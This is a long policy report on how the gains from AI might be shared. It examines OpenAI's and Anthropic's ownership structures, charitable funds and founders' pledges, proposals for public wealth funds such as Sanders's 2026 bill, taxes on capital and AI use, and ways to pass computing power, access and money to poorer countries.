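OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its 2018 charter states that its primary duty is to humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. In 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received 26 percent of the company.

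As a simplified example, suppose investors put in $10 billion and their returns are capped at 100 times that amount. They receive the first $1 trillion, and the charity receives everything above that. After the change, the charity has a 26 percent stake and receives 26 percent of the total.

| Total value | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with a 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
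| $1,000 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1,350 billion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $520 billion |
| $10,000 billion | $9,000 billion | $2,600 billion |

The two arrangements are equal when *V* − 1,000 = 0.26*V*, where *V* is the total value in billions of dollars, so the cap is better for the charity only if the total exceeds about $1,350 billion. The cap can still have the higher expected value even if the total will probably be lower than that. For example, if the company will be worth either $500 billion or $10,000 billion, the cap has the higher expected value if the larger figure is more than 2 percent likely.

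The cap was less firm than the example suggests. In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. After ten years, investors in the example could take $6,190 billion before the charity received anything, and the charity would get more under the cap than from its stake only above about $8,370 billion. The cap might also have kept the company from growing so large. Investors pressed OpenAI to restructure, and SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, could have cut the round to as little as $20 billion if the company had not done so by the end of the year.

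OpenAI replaced its profit cap when the cap became costly. The cap mattered most in the extreme outcomes that worry people about fairness, and the nonprofit gave up the most in those outcomes.

### What the nonprofit received in return

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company changed course after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. It completed the new arrangement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

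The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later on fixed terms. It gets these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but gives no number. To give the foundation as much as the cap would in the $10,000 billion example, the warrant would have to raise its share from 26 to 90 percent.

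The foundation's 26 percent stake can also shrink. If OpenAI sells new shares that make up a fifth of the enlarged company and the foundation buys none, its stake falls to 20.8 percent. The stake would probably still be worth more in dollars, because the company would have the new money, but the foundation would get a smaller share of any later gains.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's nonprofit held most of the rights to future profits and gave them up, along with much of its control, for a stake of about a quarter. He thinks the original plan would have been far worse, and compares the outcome to talking a mugger down to half your money. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), says the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". OpenAI says its board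 took advice from independent financial advisers, and Delaware hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis.

Taylor has a point about timing, because the nonprofit might have received nothing under the cap for decades. But neither Delaware's announcement nor the agreement with California gives a value for the rights the nonprofit gave up, so outsiders cannot check whether 26 percent was a fair exchange for them.

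### Who can hold OpenAI to its mission

OpenAI's foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that lets it appoint all the directors of the for-profit company and remove them at any time. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes.) As long as it keeps its Class N shares, the company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or give anyone else a vote on directors. But the foundation's board may decide to give the shares up.

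The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the foundation to give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The state can hire experts at the foundation's expense, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The notice rule gives the attorney general no automatic veto, so the state would probably have to sue to stop a change.

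Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, and for OpenAI that means all of humanity. This gives the public a stronger claim on OpenAI than on any ordinary company, but the attorney general is elected by voters in a state of about a million people. People in poorer countries cannot vote in that election and generally cannot bring a case themselves.

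The conditions also cover safety much more closely than sharing. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. Directors may still consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding prices or which countries get a product first. California obtained promises about a headquarters in the state, but the agreement sets no minimum for the foundation's spending and gives no share to any other place.

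Largely the same people run the foundation and the company. When the new structure began, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and within a year a second director had to join him in serving only on the foundation's board. Most of the foundation's directors would still be on both sides of the negotiation if, for example, the foundation wanted to sell shares at a bad time for the company. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

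The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who calls the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit "illusory" and sees no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit tried once, on 17 November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The dispute was not about sharing profits, but it showed that employees threatening to leave could defeat a board with full legal power.

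Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original restructuring, plans to track whether OpenAI uses the new structure for its charitable mission. Both attorneys general have said they will watch too, and Delaware's has said she is willing to go to court.

### What the foundation has spent

The foundation's first commitment is $25 billion, with no stated deadline, for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. Its 2025 tax filing gives an early measure of progress. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, the foundation ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It gave about $41 million, or 0.02 percent of its assets, to more than 200 organisations.

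This comparison is harsh, since the foundation had held the stake for only two months. Over the eight months before December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. The approved grants still equal about 0.6 percent of its assets. American private foundations must spend 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is a public charity, so the rule does not apply to it.

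The foundation could reasonably wait to sell its shares if it expects their price to keep rising, and a very large sale could push the price down. But waiting is harder to justify if people lose their jobs in the meantime. If the whole $167 billion were divided among everyone alive, each person would get a single payment of about $20.

### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic never had a profit cap or a charity in control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The filing describes five classes of shares, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one is for sale.

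| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | Yes | 49.9 percent of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Almost none |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | No | 50.1 percent of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

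Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Because the trust picks a majority of the board, it could in principle replace directors who put investors ahead of the company's mission. Anthropic describes the trust as a way to make sure managers balance the company's goals responsibly.

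The trust's board majority depends on a seat it does not fully control, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the trust fills that seat, one of its four, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to the employees. Without that seat, the trust and the founders each have three directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take charge once enough founders have left.

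Vacancies also weaken the trust's control. One of its directors resigned in May 2026 and the seat was still empty in late October, so for those months the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie on the six-member board. In early October neither the trust's founding agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops asked the company to publish both. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal report, also calls the trust opaque but adds that it can stop some company decisions.

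A defender can say that the founders' votes protect the mission from investors who want quick profits, and that the trust and the founders check each other. This is plausible as long as the founders want to share the benefits, but the public appoints neither the founders nor the trust.

### A company fund and the founders' gifts

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026. The first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, the 5 percent pledged to its Public Benefit Fund would be worth about $88 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may, but need not, add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If these steps compound, a tenfold rise would allow five additions,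 which could bring the fund to 15 percent.

Anthropic made the fund a wholly owned company instead of a charity so that it could switch between donations and other kinds of giving, including payments to particular groups of people. As a result, no charity regulator supervises the fund, and the shares it holds have not yet left Anthropic. Outsiders benefit only when the fund gives the shares away or sells them and spends the money.

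The founders have separately promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. If the seven of them together own 10 percent of the company, the pledge would come to $140 billion at the first-day price, more than the company's own fund would hold. They would still have $35 billion. Private givers can also act faster than governments and send money across borders more freely.

A pledge of this kind gives nobody a legal claim to the money. American courts sometimes enforce a gift promised to a named charity that relied on it, but a general promise to give has no named recipient who could sue. The Giving Pledge, through which billionaires promise to donate at least half their wealth, is, by its own description, a moral commitment and not a legal contract. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, found that among the first Americans to sign in 2010, the 32 who were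 still billionaires had together become 166 percent richer after inflation. They may still give the money away, and rising share prices can increase a fortune faster than even generous giving reduces it.

Donors can also change their minds about whom to help. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged 99 percent of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes to an initiative that, like Anthropic's fund, was set up as a company. The initiative supported a free school for poor families in East Palo Alto, and newspapers reported in 2025 that the school would close because the money was ending. The initiative had shifted its focus to biology, which may help more people in the long run, but the parents had no way to hold it to its earlier plans.

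### Developers with weaker promises

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also started as a public benefit corporation, in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped the status by May 2024. There was no announcement, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* still described xAI as a public benefit corporation that October. An assessor should therefore look up a company's current registration instead of relying on how people describe it.

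Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, but the motto was not binding. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has no public benefit status and has not committed to sharing its AI profits with anyone but its shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of its votes with roughly 13 percent of its shares. Meta still gave away its Llama models for years, which benefited the people who used them, but it had not promised to do so and could stop at any time.

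| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money? | Shareholders, including a foundation with about 26 percent | Shareholders, with 5 percent pledged to the company's own fund | Shareholders |
| Who can change the rules? | The foundation's board, after notice to two states | The founders and the trust, with employees settling some disputes | Zuckerberg, through his votes |
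| Who can sue for the public? | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | No charity regulator; only larger shareholders can enforce the duty to balance | Nobody |
| What happened when a promise became costly? | OpenAI replaced the profit cap with a stake | No test yet on sharing money | No promise to test |

In Case A, suppose charities owned 26 percent of every company and divided their share of the owners' $700 trillion equally among everyone else. Each person would get another $18,200 a year, for a total of $48,200. A 5 percent fund would add $3,500. If the owners instead kept their shares and gave away 80 percent of their income, the others would each get another $56,000, but the owners could choose the recipients and stop at any time. People would get less money from the 26 percent stake, but they would be more likely to keep getting it, provided somebody could make the charities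 pay out.

Case C shows why the wording of a charity's mission matters. A 26 percent stake in the rich nation's income would bring in about $230 trillion a year, enough to raise everyone outside that nation from $12,000 to about $36,000. But directors with a mission to benefit humanity could spend all of it at home, since their fellow citizens are part of humanity. The official with the power to object would answer to voters in the rich nation.

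## Checking public ownership and payments to citizens

The directors of a charity or company fund decide how much to pay out and to whom. A government can write payments into law and raise the money by taxing the owners of AI or taking some of their shares. Trammell and Ho compare the main schemes by how much control citizens would get over the assets that produce the income.

| Scheme | What people get | Their control over the assets | What could end the payments |
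|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | None | Donors change their minds |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate the owners | A budget vote, or owners who move away |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state votes as a shareholder for them | A law that spends the money on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | They vote as shareholders | They sell, or the government takes the shares |

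Trammell and Ho can imagine rich owners supporting everyone else indefinitely because each owner expects it of the others. A quarrel among the owners could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

The order in the table is approximate. A state that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of people with a few shares each would. Non-voting shares would give people income but no control over companies. Governments could also provide universal basic services, such as free food and housing, whoever owned the machines.

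### Cash or assets

Trammell and Ho compare the choice to the older debate over giving poor people cash or food stamps. Cash lets people decide for themselves. Someone who feared that the payments might stop could buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, while someone who trusted the government could spend everything.

There are still reasons to hand out assets. People used to living on wages may save too little. If wide ownership stops the rich from dominating politics, everyone benefits when one more person buys shares. But the buyer pays the whole cost, so too few people will buy. A public fund may also invest more cheaply than small savers and be able to buy into private companies that are closed to them.

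Shares in AI companies have another advantage for workers, because they should be worth most when AI replaces jobs. For example, a worker might face even odds of earning $50,000 a year if AI disappoints and nothing if it succeeds. Shares that pay nothing if AI disappoints and $20,000 a year if it succeeds would cost the same on average as a steady $10,000 a year, but would give the worker twice as much after losing the job.

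Governments can sometimes take assets that citizens own. In 2014 Poland moved about half the assets in citizens' private pension accounts into the state pension system. An assessor should therefore ask both whose name the shares are in and how hard it would be for the government to take them back.

### Taxing capital that can leave

Cash payments need tax revenue, and much of that now comes from wages. Anthropic (2026) points out in its *Economic Policy Framework* that American taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of all income and pay 30 percent of it in tax, while owners receive 40 percent and pay 15 percent. The government then collects 24 percent of all income. If the workers' share falls to 20 percent and tax rates stay the same, it collects 18 percent, at a time when more people need help.

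A progressive tax on capital would take a larger share from larger fortunes. In a 2024 report for the G20 group of large economies, the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that billionaires everywhere pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year, which he estimated would raise $200 billion to $250 billion from about 3,000 people. Owners in Case A could afford much higher taxes. Doubling the floor to $60,000 would take 60 percent of world income and still leave each owner about $400 million a year.

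High taxes work only if capital stays in the country. When investors leave today, the country's workers become cheaper to hire and its remaining machines become more profitable, which gives some investors a reason to stay. In a fully automated economy, nobody would need those workers, so investors would lose that reason, and even a modest tax could lead them to build all new factories elsewhere.

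Owners can move abroad too. Norway raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1 percent in 2022, and the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* counted more than 30 very rich people who left that year, many for Switzerland. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so its billionaires gain less by moving, but companies are harder to tax. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from the tax's main rules.

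Governments can more safely tax things that cannot move, such as land, or tax sales to customers within their borders. Anthropic lists levies on AI use among possible sources of revenue. A company would find it hard to escape such a levy by moving, but customers, including poor ones, would pay part of it through higher prices.

Owning shares avoids part of the problem. Trammell and Ho note that a public fund receives its dividends wherever a company does business, and even if the company moves its headquarters. But the government first has to acquire the shares.

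### The American proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold a mix of AI companies and other businesses. OpenAI did not specify how governments and companies would pay for it.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI wanted other leading developers to give up similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. An unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic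 and the administration had not discussed a stake.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to make companies hand over ten times as much. On 18 June he introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest American AI companies, which they would pay in shares. Its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets out how it would work:

- The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, including companies that reach that size later.
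- Companies with other large businesses would have to separate them, so that the public owned half of the AI business only.
- Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them.
- The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, as cash and as spending on things like health care and housing.

President Trump has talked about voluntary stakes. He told reporters in June that a partnership between AI companies and the public could be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts the government created for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a wealth fund.

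Anthropic's position is closer to Bessent's. It wants the government to extend capital accounts to all working-age adults, starting with those whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and to fund them partly with shares in AI companies. The company says the accounts must start early because they grow slowly, and could not make up for permanent job losses in the near future. Sanders's summary cites Anthropic as a supporter of national wealth funds, but the June framework lists such funds and a universal basic income only as options for a time of extreme unemployment. Anthropic says in the framework that it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that situation.

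None of these plans had become law by the autumn. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In late August the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had published no details as of July. It also warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both houses pass it first. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares, the same proportion that OpenAI reportedly offered, but to a fund of its own.

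### What the funds would pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, bases its estimate on June's share prices. The table divides each fund among 340 million Americans, with an assumed return of 4 percent a year.

| Fund | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported offer | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
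| 5 percent of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50 percent of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |
| A fund that pays everyone $30,000 | $255 trillion | $750,000 | $30,000 |

Sanders's office promises payments of more than $1,000 a year, which would come from paying out 5 percent of the fund's value each year. If the shares returned only 4 percent, the fund would shrink by about 1 percent a year and lose around 40 percent of its value in 50 years.

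The payments could also reduce the public's control. Fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold a twentieth of its holding every year, the public's stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years.

The $255 trillion fund would be worth about half of everything people now own. Sanders's fund would have to grow about 36-fold to reach that size without new money. An AI boom could bring higher returns as well as higher share prices. At a return of 20 percent a year, a fund of $51 trillion would be enough, about seven times the size of Sanders's. The funds under discussion would therefore provide a floor only if AI made their shares far more valuable, which is also when people would most need one.

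Paying everyone $30,000 from taxes would cost $10.2 trillion a year, roughly twice what the federal government now collects. The net cost would be lower at first, because people with good wages would pay much of the money back in tax.

### What the public thinks

From 18 to 29 June, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about proposed legislation that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69 percent were in favour, including 82 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans. Verasight named no outside sponsor.

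Some respondents, chosen at random, saw a version of the question that named Sanders. According to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*, it described the proposal in one sentence and then asked, "Do you support or oppose this proposal?" Support for this version was 64 percent overall and 48 percent among Republicans. If Verasight split the sample evenly, about 850 people saw each version, so the five-point overall difference between the versions could be chance.

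The question contained no arguments on either side, and people might answer differently if they heard that the companies' shareholders include pension funds. A CNBC poll, which Opinion Today (2026) listed in July, found voters wary of government ownership of companies in general. The Verasight result is good evidence that Americans like the idea of sharing AI's gains, but weaker evidence that they would support this bill after a long campaign against it.

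### Lessons from Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as examples. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a permanent fund. The state first planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived there longer, but the US Supreme Court ruled against this in 1982. Since then all eligible residents, including children, have received equal dividends. The fund now holds more than $89 billion, and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

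Alaska's dividend does not seem to stop people working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no fall in employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A payment of $30,000 a year could have a much larger effect on work.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend it pays residents. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, cutting it to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Public ownership of a large fund therefore doesn't guarantee payments to citizens, so a fund needs a firm rule for payments as well as one that protects its assets.

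Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent, puts the proceeds into a fund that invests only abroad, and spends part of the returns through the ordinary government budget instead of sending cheques to citizens. Trammell and Ho consider this closer to universal basic services. Since 2001, governments have aimed to spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return, currently 3 percent a year. The fund holds more than $300,000 per person, so 3 percent is about $9,000 per person a year, eleven times what Sanders's fund would pay at a 4 percent return.

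Both funds began with oil, which cannot move to another country. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different for the comparison to work. Schena (2026) defines a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests surplus state revenue, and the US government has no surplus. It could borrow to buy shares, but taxpayers would still owe the debt if the shares fell.

Norway also shares the costs of its oil industry, which makes its high tax less discouraging to investors. Suppose an investor considers a $100 project that should return $150. If the state in effect pays 78 percent of the cost and takes 78 percent of the proceeds, the investor puts in $22 and gets back $33, still a 50 percent gain. If the state pays nothing and takes half the proceeds, the investor would put in $100 and get back only $75, so the project doesn't go ahead.

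Sanders's bill would not affect past investments in this way, because companies have already spent the money. But it would take half of any new company that reached $200 million in AI sales. A founder who expected this could keep sales just below that amount or start the company abroad. The Center Square reports that critics warn the bill would drive AI businesses offshore. The bill's rules against moving abroad apply to companies whose managers stay in the United States or whose shareholders remain mostly the same, so they would do little about a company that started in another country. A government could reduce the problem by taxing only existing shares, or by paying part of new companies' costs, as Norway does.

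### A regulator that owns shares

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership would tie the public interest to AI companies' profits and share prices. If a safety rule cut the value of these companies by a tenth, a fund with half their shares would lose $700 billion, and each person's yearly payment would fall by $82. With a 5 percent stake, the payment would fall by about $8. A larger stake therefore gives a government more power to restrain the companies, but also more reason not to use it.

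The conflict could arise soon. When Axios reported OpenAI's offer in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation and weak profits.

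Supporters can reply that governments already profit from companies through taxes and still regulate them. Sanders's bill would also require the commissioners to promote public safety, worker welfare and fair competition. But a president who nominated the commissioners would also appoint many of the officials who regulate AI. Norway reduces the conflict by limiting its fund to 10 percent of any company's voting shares and spreading the money over thousands of companies. That gives the public less control over any one company, so a government has to decide whether it mainly wants income or influence.

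Personal accounts would not remove the conflict either. If every voter owned AI shares, politicians might find strict rules even harder to pass.

### Shares that lose value

AI shares may also lose much of their value. Fortune (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and argues that a government stake in companies losing so much money would be a bailout. This criticism is fair if the government buys shares or promises to cover losses. But Sanders's fund would pay nothing for its shares, and the bill would forbid using the fund's money to rescue AI companies. His office says the companies would bear the losses if values fell.

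But if share prices halved, the $820 payment would drop to $410, and households that had come to rely on it would lose income. A fund could smooth the payments by paying out a percentage of its average value over several years, as Alaska has done since 2018, or by gradually exchanging AI shares for a wider mix of investments. A wider mix would be steadier but would protect workers less well if AI companies took over much of the economy.

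### Citizens of other countries

Sanders argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but his fund would pay only Americans. If it earned a 4 percent return and paid everyone on Earth equally, each person would get about $34 a year. Foreign shareholders would also lose half their holdings in the companies' AI businesses. One of these shareholders is Norway's fund, which owns more than 1 percent of many large American technology companies, so the bill would transfer some of Norway's public wealth to the United States.

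A government could answer that it is responsible to its own citizens first, and that other countries are free to tax AI companies or buy shares in them. Few poor countries have AI companies to tax or much money to invest. OpenAI's paper says solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder, but the fund it proposes is for citizens.

A national fund can produce the inequality in Case C if the rich nation's government owns every AI company and divides the profits equally among its own citizens. In Case A, a worldwide fund that owned half of all income-earning assets could pay everyone $50,000 if nearly all income came from capital. A 50 percent stake can therefore narrow the gap within one country or across the world, depending on whether the fund belongs to that country's citizens or to everyone.

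## Checking how benefits reach other countries

Even a fund owned by everyone would need a way to get its benefits across borders. In their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis and colleagues describe three things that leading countries and companies could share: the means to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. An assessor should check which of these a programme offers, because free access to a chatbot will not satisfy a government that wants its own AI industry or a family that needs money for rent.

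### Sharing the means to build AI

Building AI requires computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Governments or a development bank could share computing power by buying chips or renting time in a commercial data centre. Developers in poorer countries would apply for computing time, which managers would allot by agreed criteria. A developer might then adapt an existing model to Yoruba or to local crop diseases. European countries already pool money in a similar way to run CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

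A country needs several things at once to benefit from AI. Computing hours are of little use without engineers, and engineers need data, electricity and internet access. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Trained people also leave, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

Countries that give chips away lose more than the price of the chips. Their own companies want the same chips, and if frontier research slowed, new medicines could arrive later for everyone, including the recipients. Competing with the leaders would be far too expensive for most recipients anyway. Dennis and colleagues expected in early 2025 that the computing for a single training run could cost as much as $1 billion by 2027.

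This channel also carries the most serious safety risks, because someone could use the shared resources to build a dangerous system. Renting out computing is safer than donating chips, because donated chips are hard to take back, but it gives the recipient less independence.

Some of these investments may not last. The Windfall Trust argues that if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, helping poorer countries will depend less on building their capabilities and more on guaranteed access and redistribution. Training for programmers could lose most of its value within a few years, while power lines and internet cables would still be useful.

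### Sharing access to finished systems

A developer can run a model in its own data centres and let people abroad use it through an app or an interface that other software can call. It can also publish the model for anyone to download. A government, charity or company can pay part of the price, or the developer can charge less in poorer countries.

Price matters less than it did. In January 2025, moderate monthly use of a leading model through such an interface cost about $18, which Dennis and colleagues estimate was 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the same use would cost less than 20 cents by the end of 2026. But the newest models cost more, and a $20 monthly subscription costs more than a fifth of average monthly income in a low-income country.

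When Dennis and colleagues wrote, no leading developer charged less in poorer countries, partly because customers elsewhere could pretend to live there. OpenAI has since launched a cheaper subscription in India, which cost 399 rupees a month (about $4.50) when it was introduced in August 2025. That November, OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year. These offers help people now, but India is also OpenAI's second-largest market, and a company can end an introductory offer whenever it likes.

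Recipients need a device, a connection and a system that works in their language. The UN's scientific panel on AI found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (November 2026). In some of these languages, users can also get around safety protections more easily. A developer that expands access without testing for these problems could give people a worse product and increase the risk of misuse. The panel also found documented benefits from AI applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture. Such narrow tools are harder to turn into weapons.

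Companies can share licences where patents are the obstacle. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) recommends patent pools for important AI techniques, like those used in medicine. A year of HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 per person in 2000. By 2023, a year of standard treatment cost less than $45, largely because Indian companies could make generic versions. Patents are a smaller part of the problem in AI, where companies protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret.

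### Sharing money

A government can tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or a company can give away part of its profits. Several countries could also set up a fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays dividends abroad. Recipients can spend the money on AI, clinics or food, so a dollar in cash is often worth more to them than a dollar of computing time.

Money sent to another country still has to reach its people. A poor country can pay them without a large welfare bureaucracy, as Togo did during the pandemic, when it sent cash to hundreds of thousands of people through their mobile phones. Paying governments is simpler than paying citizens directly, but officials may divert the money. Bypassing the government may look like foreign interference.

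Dennis and colleagues also ask whether every country should get the same amount. If a $3 billion fund were divided equally among about 130 low- and middle-income countries, each would get about $23 million, or about $2,300 for each person in Tuvalu and less than two cents for each person in India. Dividing the fund by population would give each person in those countries about 45 cents.

| What is shared | What the recipient needs | Cost to the giver | Safety risk | Who can stop it |
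|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means to build AI | Electricity, engineers, data and connections, all together | High, including scarce chips and trade secrets | High, because new developers may build dangerous systems | The cloud provider, but hardly anyone once chips or methods have left |
| Access to systems | Devices, connections and a model that works in local languages | Moderate, mostly the cost of running the system | Moderate, and higher if people can download the model | The supplier, unless people have downloaded the model |
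| Money | A way to pay people and honest administrators | The sum itself | Low, unless recipients spend it on dangerous technology | The donor |

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford initiative, instead divides the subject into three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology along with the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Because safety is a pillar, a programme that handed out dangerous systems would fail as benefit sharing, however generous it was. Developing countries could still object if the countries that already have such systems decide alone what is dangerous.

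### Taxing AI where people use it

Countries without data centres could also tax AI use themselves. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, named after the small pieces of text in which companies measure and bill AI use. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that sells $1 of AI service to a user in Argentina would pay Argentina 10 cents, even if the model runs in Texas.

Companies could underreport use, so Irwin and colleagues propose three levels of checking:

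1. The cloud provider that runs the model compares the company's reported token count with its own records.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. Norway taxes oil in a similar way, using standard prices set by a board.
3. As a last resort, auditors inspect the model itself.

The first two levels rely on methods that researchers have not yet perfected. A country without data centres would also depend on records kept by a foreign cloud provider, which might belong to the company it is taxing. An ordinary sales tax on the bill would be a simpler start, like the value-added tax South Africa has charged on foreign digital services since 2014. But a tax on tokens could also raise money from free services, which a sales tax cannot.

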